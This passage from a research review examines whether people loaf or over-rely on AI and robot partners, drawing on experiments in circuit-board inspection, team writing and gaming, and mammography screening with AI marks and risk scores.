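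The robot introduced two other differences. Its record was perfect for three blocks, which gave people good reason to trust it, and its red marks may have drawn their eyes away from the rest of the board. In earlier experiments that Kunar reports, untrained people searching mammograms without a robot or teammate missed far more cancers when computer marks were missing or in the wrong place.

Learning to trust the robot could lead to loafing, because the collective effort model predicts more loafing beside a capable partner. But people may also learn to trust a tool that they do not regard as a partner. The first two rows of the table are the groups in the experiment, and the other rows are groups that could be added to separate the effects of trust and loafing.

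| Group | Few unmarked defects | Visible marks | Marks proved reliable | Partner shares the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | No | No | No | No |
| After the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alone, on boards with only the five missed defects | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alone, with the same marks from a scanning tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| After the robot, without seeing its marks | No | No | No | Yes |

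The group with the scanning tool would be the most useful. The experimenters would tell these students that a program had added the marks and that they alone were responsible for the boards. If they missed as many defects as people working after the robot, there would be no sign that having a partner mattered. If they missed fewer, the likely reason would be that the people working after the robot believed a teammate shared the job.

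The group inspecting boards with only five defects would show how much the rarity of defects contributes. To separate the effect of trust from the effect of the marks, researchers would need one more group, in which the scanning tool makes an obvious mistake early.

### How many defects escape

A factory manager may care less about why inspectors miss defects than about how many reach customers. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, or 94.8%, and missed 5.2%. People working after it then missed 34% of what was left, so the share that escaped both checks was

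*5.2% × 0.34 = 1.8%*

If they had found these defects as often as people working alone, they would have missed only about 15% of them, and 0.8% of all defects would have gone undetected. Here is the same calculation for 1,000 defects.

| Who checks the boards | Defects that escape per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A person alone | About 200 |
| The robot alone | 52 |
| The robot, then a person who searches as people did after the robot | 18 |
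| The robot, then a person who searches as people did alone | 8 |

The first row uses the 80% of defects that people working alone found over the whole session. The researchers report that these people found an average of 19.27 out of 96, which would be 20%. The 19.27 must be either the average number found in each block of 24 or the average number missed out of 96. Either way, the share found is 80%.

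Less careful searching more than doubles the number of escaped defects, from 8 to 18 per 1,000. The human and the robot together still let through less than a tenth as many as a person alone. With a robot this good, loafing cannot make the pair worse than a single human inspector, because only 52 defects would escape even if the person did nothing. A less careful person still prevents 34 of those 52 escapes, compared with 44 for a fully careful person.

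The calculation assumes that people find the same share of missed defects no matter when the robot fails. In the experiment, the robot made no mistakes on the first 240 boards. A factory robot would probably make mistakes throughout the day, which might keep inspectors more alert, though they might become less alert if it made far fewer mistakes.

It also assumes that inspectors leave the robot's correct marks in place, although the software let them remove any mark, and that the robot's misses are no harder for people to see than other defects. The second assumption held here, since people working alone found 85% of the five defects the robot missed and 80% of all defects. A real robot might miss the same hairline cracks that people miss, and then more defects would go undetected.

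The figure of 18 escaped defects per 1,000 comes from only 20 students and five defects each. Allowing for chance variation among the students gives a range of roughly 10 to 25.

### Earlier and later experiments

Onnasch and Panayotidis had already found no effect of a robot partner on output in their gift-bag experiment, *Social Loafing with Robots* (2020). Participants did the task once alone, while the partner did it separately, and once with the partner, when both put their bags in a shared box. The researchers had expected people to loaf more beside a robot than beside a person, because a robot is less likely to make people feel judged.

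The gift-bag experiment found no effect on output, which is compatible with the circuit-board finding. Filling bags is an additive task, like rope pulling, so a good partner did not make anyone's work redundant. A possible drop appeared only in reported effort in the gift-bag experiment and only in performance in the circuit-board experiment.

Nobody seems to have repeated the circuit-board experiment with a robot since 2023. The closest follow-up is the second version of Cymek's letter search, in which people checked after a supposed human partner. The partner's marks covered every target in the first three blocks but disappeared in the fourth, leaving nine targets unmarked. People who followed the partner found an average of 3.05 of the nine, and people working alone found 3.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, Cymek assigned participants to the groups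 at random.

The letter search therefore does not support a large loss after a run of perfect marks. But it was much harder than the circuit-board task, and people who find only about a third of the targets have less room to get worse. Second inspectors may also have realized something was wrong when all the marks suddenly disappeared. They searched slightly more of each image in the last block, while people working alone searched less.

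The Berlin researchers used a robot because people tend to treat machines with bodies as social partners, and they expected any loafing to be strongest with a robot. They also recommended testing AI without a body. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined people overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, which give no visible sign of failure. People often seemed fully engaged but missed these defects, and many were highly confident afterwards.

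Seeing the AI fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the AI had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, and they don't compare overseeing an AI with working alone. They are evidence of how quickly people start trusting a machine again after it fails, but they provide little evidence about loafing.

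The Berlin researchers suggested that future experiments record brain activity to find out whether people are paying attention to what they uncover. In *Looks Fine to Me*, physiological measures varied widely from person to person but changed little with how well each person oversaw the AI. People who caught a defect tended to spend longer on the task and to pause more often without typing.

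## Groups with an AI member, and whether the theory of loafing fits them

In a group task, an AI can contribute ideas, text or judgements to a joint product, whereas an inspector who follows a robot only corrects its work. Few experiments compare people working beside such an AI with people doing the same task alone. Some compare people who have an AI partner with people who have a human one, which shows whether an AI causes more loafing than a person does, but not whether it causes any. Others give every participant an AI, so they have no comparison group working without one.

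### Writing and brainstorming with an AI

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners shared a workspace where they could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. The AI could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ads. Software logged every message and edit.

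People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more work. They also sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of these contained suggestions, instructions and plans, so they had moved from writing to directing. They produced 50% more ads per worker, with better text but worse images. It is hard to tell whether they worked less overall, because there is no obvious way to convert edits into messages. Measuring effort by edits alone would seem to show heavy loafing.

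The length of what people write is also hard to interpret. *Collaboration With AI-Based Teammates* (Siemon and Wank, 2021) found no significant difference in how people rated their co-workers' effort, but people working with an AI-based teammate made shorter and less detailed contributions. They may have tried less hard, or left out courtesies and explanations that a human colleague would expect. In Ju and Aral's experiment, the share of social and emotional messages was 23% higher in conversations between two people than in those between a person and an AI.

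Groups with several human members might behave differently from pairs. In *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026), 28 people in seven groups of four brainstormed and evaluated ideas on the chat platform Discord with a chatbot's help. Some participants left the effort to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing. The experiment is good evidence that people respond in different ways, but it only weakly supports the claim that there is no average loss of effort. Members of a group influence one another, so the data are closer to seven independent observations than 28.

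*Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) also found no uniform effect in a series of experiments. Whether people loafed depended on how present the AI seemed to them and how confident they were in what they know (their knowledge self-efficacy). An average across everyone could therefore hide losses among some people and gains among others.

### Asking people whether they loafed

*Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021) reported clearer signs of loafing. The researchers asked 102 people to imagine choosing a company's new fleet of cars. Participants read test reports on five models and decided whether to recommend each one. A text chatbot gave its verdict when asked, and the researchers told participants that it performed as well as a real person. On average, participants sent it almost six queries per car.

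Every participant had the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show that it reduced anyone's effort. Stieglitz and colleagues instead compared two questionnaires, one about loafing in teams generally and one about loafing with the chatbot. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, but the correlation was only 0.34, so general loafing accounted for about 12% of the variation in loafing with the chatbot.

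The chatbot questionnaire also mixed effort with usefulness. It asked whether people had only skimmed the reports, which is a reasonable sign of low effort, but also whether the chatbot had made the task easier and quicker. Someone who read every report closely would therefore score higher for loafing if they found the chatbot helpful.

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied whether the AI's place in a group matters. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners played consultants to a fictional high school. They held three video discussions, on a set of school pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. A cartoon-like voice agent called Lisa took part in each. The researchers had given Lisa a position to argue for without telling the participants.

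Each pair used three versions of the video platform. In one, Lisa sat at a virtual table with them and could speak whenever there was a lull. In another, she waited at the edge and could only raise her hand until someone invited her in. In the third, she was absent from the discussion, but each person could visit her in a private room. One member of each pair had instructions to hold a strong preference, and the other had a flexible one.

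After each discussion, participants answered questions about how much responsibility they had left to the AI. People with a strong preference reported less loafing when Lisa sat at the table. Among people with a flexible preference, reported loafing did not differ significantly between the versions.

The statistics behind this result are weak. Only 18 people had the strong-preference role. Johnson and colleagues report an overall test of χ² = 5.76 with two degrees of freedom and p = .046, but those figures give p = .056, just above the usual cut-off. They also describe the result in two ways. In the text, loafing was lower with Lisa at the table than in either of the other versions, but in a figure caption it was lower both at the table and at the edge than with private rooms. The caption fits what people did better, since most pairs who invited Lisa to the table left her there, which made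 the table and edge versions much alike.

Even a solid difference would show only that the same AI can have different effects depending on where the software puts it. It would not show that an AI causes or prevents loafing, because no pair held a discussion without Lisa.

### Replacing a human teammate

An experiment with the video game Super Mario Party came closer to measuring what people contribute. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) reported that putting an automated player in a team reduced the team's performance, trust and individual effort. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes the set-up. Participants fetched ingredients for a recipe in one-minute rounds, first alone and then in 110 two-person teams. Two teams played side by side on the same screen and had to avoid bumping into each other.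 After six rounds, the experimenters replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI, and everyone played six more.

Teams that had one person replaced with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the last round. Based on solo scores, the replacement should have raised a team's total by about 9%, because the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round alone and the average person collected 6.4.

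As in Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, the loss could come from reduced effort or poor coordination. The evidence for reduced effort comes from surveys, in which people reported less motivation and effort after the AI joined. There is also direct evidence of poor coordination. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people became worse at anticipating other players' movements and bumped into them more often. It also reports that individual human players became less productive, but a person can collect fewer ingredients without trying less if a faster partner reaches them first.

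The recovery suggests that coordination explains much of the loss. The gap closed within six minutes of play, roughly as expected if people were learning how a new partner moved. If dislike of the AI had been lowering their effort, the gap should have lasted, because people were even more suspicious of the AI after playing with it than before. Teams of highly skilled players had no loss and collected slightly more with the AI.

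The teams without an AI also kept partners with whom they had already played six rounds. A new human partner might have disrupted a team as much as the AI did. Kogut replied that neighbouring all-human teams got worse too, although neither of their members had changed. But those teams shared the screen with an unfamiliar player, so poorer coordination could also explain their loss. Giving some teams a new human partner would have shown whether a new human was as disruptive as the AI.

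### Whether a person's effort still matters

The collective effort model describes a chain of links from a person's effort to an outcome they value. None of these links requires the partner to be human, and an AI can strengthen some of them as well as weaken them.

An AI can strengthen the link between effort and personal performance. A chatbot may help someone get further with a half-formed idea, in which case the model predicts more effort. Most of Matussek and colleagues' participants used their chatbot this way. People who doubt their knowledge may expect little from trying harder, which could explain why self-efficacy mattered in Elshan and colleagues' experiments. In the car experiment, people who rated their knowledge of cars lower scored slightly higher on loafing with the chatbot (correlation about 0.2), but it can also be sensible to ask for help with an unfamiliar subject.

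How much personal performance adds to the group's result depends on the kind of task. Suppose a group needs one right answer to each of 100 questions and can recognise it when someone offers it. If the AI gets a share *a* of the questions right and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, each right answer from the person adds, on average,

*1 − a*

right answers to the group's total. A person beside an AI that gets 90% right adds a tenth of an answer for each one they work out. Beside an AI that gets 50% right, they add half an answer. In an additive task, such as collecting ingredients, everything a person contributes counts in full however good the partner is.

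The model therefore predicts a large drop in effort beside a good AI that answers the same questions, a smaller drop beside a poor one, and little change in an additive task. The loss of effort reported in the Super Mario experiment is hard to reconcile with the last prediction, because every ingredient still counted. Perhaps people thought that such a capable partner would earn the team its bonus anyway. If not, the model can explain the loss only by a less enjoyable task or a less valued group.

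Ju and Aral's experiment suggests a sharper test, because their AI was good at text and weaker at images. Delegating more to it was associated with better text but not better images. If people adjust their effort to how much their own work adds, they should leave the text to the AI and keep working on the images. The 73% drop in text edits fits the first half of this prediction. Testing the second half would require checking whether people with an AI partner worked on the images at least as much as people with a human partner.

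The person also has to notice what the AI is good at. In experiments reported in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) had 239 people make criminal justice decisions with advice from an AI. In some conditions, they tried to induce loafing by first showing people a series of correct decisions from the AI. These participants did poorly when the AI later made a mistake. This fits the model, but as with the circuit-board robot, people may have learned to trust a reliable source of advice without seeing it as a partner.

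### Who can judge a person's contribution

An AI can record everything its partner does, but it doesn't normally judge a partner for doing little or report them to a manager. When one person works with an AI, there may be no colleague to see who did what. If nobody else checks, the model of loafing predicts that the person will loaf more than they would with a human partner.

An individual's contribution can be easier for an outside evaluator to identify in a human–AI pair than in a pair of people, because a manager who knows what the AI produced can work out what the person added. In the control-room experiments, pairs of people showed no loss of effort when they expected individual feedback. If concern about being judged explains this result, the same should hold for a person working with an AI.

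In Johnson and colleagues' discussions, the judgment participants felt came from their human partner. Participants admitted that they disagreed with Lisa more politely than they would have in a private room because their partner was watching, and one was "afraid of the judgment of other humans". This may explain why loafing scores were lower with Lisa at the table, where each person could see whether the other was thinking about what she said. In private rooms, a person could accept her arguments unseen, and participants did often bring back her ideas without noticing that she had steered them.

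The criminal justice experiments included a human approver from outside the team, whose validation made the decision process more visible. This and other forms of transparency mostly left overall accuracy unchanged, but people who received only explanations of the AI's advice were better at overriding its mistakes. An approver may lead the person deciding to take more care, in order to look competent, or less care, because someone else will catch errors.

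### Letting an AI down

People in human teams have reasons to work besides the result. If they slack, a colleague has to do more, which is unfair and may damage the relationship. In the collective effort model, a colleague's goodwill is one of the outcomes people value. An AI doesn't get tired or resentful, so a person who cares about treating teammates fairly and keeping their goodwill has less reason to work hard alongside one.

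Ju and Aral argue that people delegate more freely to an AI than to a colleague because they can give it more than its share of the work without owing it a favor or worrying about overburdening it. Their participants did delegate more to the AI, but they may have done so because it was fast and wrote well. In economic games, where a partner's speed and skill don't matter, people tend to expect an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, yet they take advantage of it more. This is better evidence that people feel less obliged to an AI, although taking more money in a game isn't the same as making less effort at work.

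Personality scores in the car experiment are consistent with this. People who were more conscientious reported much less loafing in their usual teams (a correlation of −0.50), but hardly less with the chatbot (−0.13, not statistically significant). Agreeableness was not related to loafing with the chatbot either. Stieglitz and colleagues suggest that this is because no human colleague has to make up for the missing effort when the partner is a chatbot. Their questionnaire also mixed effort with usefulness, which may have hidden the relationship, since conscientious people can find a chatbot useful too.

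An AI teammate could also increase effort. People sometimes work less when they suspect that a teammate is slacking, because they don't want to do the work for both. An AI that visibly does its share gives them no such reason to hold back. The net effect should therefore depend on which human teammates the AI is compared with. People might work less beside an AI than beside a friend they don't want to let down, but more than beside a colleague they consider lazy.

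### Whether the group is worth working for

The model predicts less loafing in groups whose members value belonging to them. In the Super Mario experiment, 84% of participants preferred playing with their human teammates, even though the AI played better and good team performance earned a bonus. Harvard Business Review reports that teams became less sociable when the AI joined. Kogut linked this to lower motivation, effort and trust.

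AI was a more welcome partner in a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 791 professionals worked on real product development problems alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. People working alone with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. They also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions than people working alone without AI.

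These results don't contradict those from the video game, because the comparisons differ. An AI can be a worse teammate than a person but still better than none. In the game, an AI that couldn't talk replaced a human teammate. At Procter & Gamble, professionals gained an AI that could hold a conversation, and none of them lost a colleague to it.

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, people worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Most other experiments lack a group of people working alone without AI. But the experiment mainly measured the quality and balance of the solutions and people's emotions. Better solutions don't show that people worked harder, since the AI may have supplied the improvement. With a measure of human effort, the same four groups could show whether an AI causes loafing, whether a human colleague does, and whether the losses of effort add up when a pair also has an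 AI.

A sense of belonging may also take longer than one laboratory session to develop. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, made this point about the circuit-board experiment, in which students worked with the robot only once. People who work with the same AI for months may come to value it as a partner, or they may stop thinking about it.

### Feeling responsible beside a machine

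People might also loaf beside an AI because they feel it is partly responsible for the outcome. In the car experiment, loafing with the chatbot correlated strongly (0.71) with attributing responsibility to it. Yet the Berlin students who inspected circuit boards after a robot felt about as responsible as those working alone, and still found fewer of the defects the robot had missed.

The studies may disagree partly because they asked about responsibility in different ways. Stieglitz and colleagues used a single scale running from "I was fully responsible" to full responsibility for the chatbot, so people could give the chatbot some responsibility only by giving up some of their own. The Berlin students rated their own responsibility without having to divide it with the robot. People can believe that a machine contributed to a mistake and still feel fully answerable for it.

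The correlation also doesn't show the direction of cause. People may relax because the chatbot seems to be in charge, or they may simply copy its verdicts and afterwards say, accurately, that it made the decision. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel before the task, for example by telling some of them that they alone will have to justify the result, and then measure their effort.

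### Teammate or tool

Since the 1990s, Clifford Nass and others have argued that people treat computers as social actors, applying rules such as politeness, turn-taking and fairness without thinking, even though they know machines have no feelings. Stieglitz and colleagues cite work in which people felt team spirit after researchers grouped them with a computer. If these habits extend to effort, findings about loafing in human groups should also apply to people working with AI partners.

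Some of what people did with Lisa fits this view. Participants rarely ignored her raised hand for long, and one described following "normal coworker norms". But they were also quick to dismiss her. Once two people agreed, they often felt no need to persuade her, and one participant called her "auxiliary". The same people could treat her sometimes as a colleague and sometimes as software. In the version with private rooms, they used her mostly as a source of information.

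The opposing view is that an AI is a tool, so reducing effort when using one is not "social" loafing. We don't say that an accountant who uses a calculator is loafing. Stieglitz and colleagues partly concede this with their term "smart loafing", which means reducing effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" to mean following a machine's recommendations mindlessly. When the recommendation is wrong, this is automation bias, which can happen to someone who has never thought of the machine as a group member.

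Evidence for social loafing beside an AI has to involve the fear of being judged by the AI, the wish to treat it fairly or the value of belonging to a group with it, because these are the parts of the theory that need a social partner. A correct prediction from the collective effort model is not enough, since its claim that people try less when their effort adds little applies to a calculator as much as to a colleague. Politeness is not enough either. A person may thank a chatbot out of habit and reduce their effort only because its answers are good.

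An experiment could isolate them by giving everyone the same contributions from the same AI and changing only the description. The researchers would tell some participants that the contributions came from a human teammate, others that they came from an AI teammate, and others that they came from a software tool. Participants could believe they had a human teammate, because people often fail to notice that a teammate in a text conversation is an AI. Another group would do the task alone. The researchers would also have to show everyone the same record of the partner's accuracy, because people may expect a human, an AI teammate and a tool to be right at different rates.

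| Effort in the experiment | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Equally low with the AI teammate and the tool, and higher alone | People rely on good output, and calling the AI a teammate adds nothing |
| Lower with the AI teammate than with the tool | Sharing a task with an AI causes loafing beyond ordinary reliance |
| Higher with the AI teammate than with the tool | Treating the AI as a member of the group protects effort |
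| Lower with the AI teammate than with the human teammate | People feel less obliged to an AI than to a person |

Researchers need to randomly assign participants to the descriptions of their partner. Ju and Aral found that people who recognised their partner as an AI sent more messages about the task and fewer personal ones. Recognising the AI may have changed their behaviour, but people who already treated their partner like a machine may also have been more likely to notice that it was one.

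The experiment would be more informative if half of each group expected someone to evaluate their individual work. If people put in less effort partly because they can hide in a team, expecting evaluation should raise effort more among those working with an AI teammate than among those using a tool that produces the same output.

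## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI marks

Radiologists who read breast X-rays (mammograms) for screening programmes are much more practised searchers than the students in Berlin. In most of Europe, their programmes also already use redundancy by having two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this double reading works in Germany. The radiologists read independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. Of every 1,000 women in a group of about 460,000, 118 had their mammograms discussed, 42 were recalled and 6 had cancer.

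AI can mark suspicious spots on the image or give the whole examination a risk score, which may determine how many radiologists read it. It can also replace one of the two readers. Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist and an AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

### Where radiologists look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

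| Average per radiologist | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Cancer-free examinations correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Overall accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |

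The share looked at includes only the area near where the eyes paused, so it leaves out anything a radiologist noticed in peripheral vision. The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than one without.

With AI, the radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast. They took as long as before, spent more of that time on the cancers and judged the examinations more accurately, so the smaller search area wasn't simply a sign of loafing. As in the circuit-board experiment, the area a person searches is an unreliable measure of effort, because it can shrink when people try less or when they have a better idea of where to look.

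In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, one radiologist read the mammogram of a healthy 72-year-old woman whom the AI rated as low risk, looking at 12.3% of the breast without AI and 9.2% with it. This is only one reading, but it suggests that a reassuring score can narrow a search even when there is no strong mark to attract the eye. A narrower search would give the radiologist less chance of seeing a cancer that the AI had overlooked.

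AI marks can improve a radiologist's average accuracy even while she misses more of the cancers the AI leaves unmarked. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, including 8 of the 10 that an AI would leave unmarked. With the AI's help, she finds 83 of the 90 marked cancers but only 4 of the 10 unmarked ones. Her total rises from 80 to 87, but she now misses 6 of the 10 cancers that the screening programme relies on her alone to find.

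In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out that the AI alone was more accurate than the radiologists using it. On these examinations, the radiologists would have done better to trust it more. That may not be true in ordinary screening, where the mammograms and the AI's mistakes can differ.

### Cancers without a mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied unmarked cancers directly by choosing many examinations on which an AI had failed. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 examinations with cancer and had wrongly marked 14 of the 20 without. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read all 60 examinations without AI, then again with it six weeks later.

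The median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed when reading without AI, but only 39% when reading with it. With AI, the readers' eyes also paused slightly less often on these examinations, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In a news article by Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

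Pauses fell by only about 6%, though, while detection fell by almost half. Reduced looking could explain this if the missing pauses would have been on the cancers. But some readers may have looked at a cancer without taking it in, as the Berlin researchers suspected of their students, or decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

The readers also became less willing to recall women when the AI had marked something harmless. They correctly cleared 39% of these examinations with AI, compared with 21% without it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

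Because everyone read without AI first, the readers might also have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI. That would have lowered detection of the missed cancers and raised the number of healthy women correctly cleared. A group that read twice without AI would show whether this happened. However, the readers' gaze changed only on examinations that the AI got wrong, which is evidence against this being the full explanation.

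How much this loss matters depends on how many cancers the AI misses. If it leaves a share *f* of cancers unmarked, and detection of those falls by 32 percentage points, then detection of the marked cancers has to rise by

*32 × f / (1 − f)*

percentage points for the total to stay the same. That is 3.6 points if the AI misses one cancer in ten and 8 points if it misses one in five. In the test set of Taib and colleagues, where it missed 35%, the figure is 17 points. Their result is a warning about individual cancers, and it doesn't imply that screening with AI finds fewer cancers overall.

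In the German study of everyday screening, the AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal before anyone read them. Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. The shorter times aren't evidence of less care, because Eisemann and colleagues could not time readings without AI, and normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway.

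The number of cancers found is more informative. Since the AI also assessed examinations that radiologists read without seeing its results, its "normal" tags allow a comparison:

| Examinations the AI tagged as normal | Radiologists saw the AI's results | Radiologists did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
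| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists who used the AI found 20 cancers. They would have found about 36 at the rate of those who worked without it. This fits the idea that the tag made them less careful, but the evidence is weak. The difference could just about be due to chance, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Those who used it also sent the same share of examinations to discussion as those who didn't, which doesn't suggest that they read more casually.

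Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall of 16 cancers, the AI helped find many more. When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer.

### Accepting a wrong rating

A radiologist who has searched a mammogram thoroughly can also go wrong by accepting the AI's opinion of what she has seen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image is. HealthDay News (2023) reports that 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside an AI's suggested rating. The suggestions for the first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, as the robot's perfect record did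 in the circuit-board experiment. Some of the suggestions for the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did significantly worse when the suggestion was wrong.

This is automation bias, but it isn't necessarily reduced effort. A radiologist who studies a lump closely and then changes her rating to match the AI's has not reduced her effort. Her mistake is giving the AI's opinion too much weight, so looking longer would not help. Another radiologist might glance at the image and copy the AI's rating, which would be both. The ratings alone do not show which happened. RSNA (2023), which publishes the journal, reported that the researchers planned to use eye tracking next.

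Wrong AI ratings can mislead radiologists even when they are shown the reasons for them. In an experiment by Pesapane and others, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. Deliberately wrong advice still swayed the decision in about one case in five. Radiologists with more expertise were affected less, but not immune.

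### Fewer readings by design

The Swedish MASAI trial deliberately reduced human checking. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7% with the highest score, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. Readers saw the score from the start but were told to display the AI's marks only at the end of their own reading.

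Hernström and colleagues found that AI-supported screening cut the number of readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers detected by 29%, with almost the same number of false alarms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then included interval cancers in the analysis in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

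| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance (p = .41), and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more. What the trial established is that interval cancers did not rise by 20% or more, the limit that the researchers had set in advance.

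Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light in that time without AI. Some may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and others might never have caused harm. The researchers plan to follow the women into the next round, which should help to show how much earlier detection helps them.

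The trial's main lesson about loafing is that less human checking need not mean more missed cancers. The trial removed the second reader from most examinations but did not measure how hard the remaining reader worked. That reader may have searched more carefully because nobody else would look, or less carefully because the AI had given a low score.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers. They hoped readers would raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low risk, and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high risk. This approach deliberately uses the low-prevalence effect. The danger is that readers also miss the occasional cancer with a low score.

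Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now checking for this by running the same AI on the examinations that radiologists read without it. They can then compare how well radiologists did on low-risk examinations with and without knowing the score. Because the trial assigned women to the AI group at random, this will be a fairer test than the German comparison.

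Readers showed no obvious sign of becoming complacent as the trial went on. Screening with AI had found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to use the AI and perhaps trusted it more. But the difference could have grown even if readers were missing more low-scoring cancers, as long as they were getting better at spotting the high-scoring ones.

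### Knowing that the AI will read afterwards

MASAI's hidden marks and the German alerts let radiologists search before the AI shows them where to look, so the AI doesn't steer their first search. Radiologists may still search less carefully because they expect the AI to point out anything they miss. People in the Berlin experiments did not reduce their effort when another person was going to check after them, but radiologists might find an AI more dependable than a colleague, or worry less about being judged by it.

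These mammography studies do not test whether radiologists read less carefully when an AI is also reading. MASAI and the German study compare the final results of screening, so the AI's help could hide a less careful first reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results before the discussion stage, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). But the study used the same human readings to judge screening with and without AI. If the radiologists had relaxed because an AI was also reading, the results for two radiologists without AI would have been worse too, making the AI look more useful than it was.

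In a direct test, researchers would switch the alerts on in randomly chosen sessions and tell the radiologists at the start of each session whether they were on. Alerts would appear only after a radiologist had made a first judgement, so the images would look the same in both kinds of session until then. If radiologists missed more cancers in these first judgements when they knew an alert could follow, the expectation of help would be the likely cause.

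Such a test would need to run for months, because everyday feedback could make radiologists rely on the AI more over time. They find out at once when the AI marks a cancer they missed, but it may take up to two years for anyone to discover a cancer that both they and the AI missed.

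## Recruiters given better and worse AI advice

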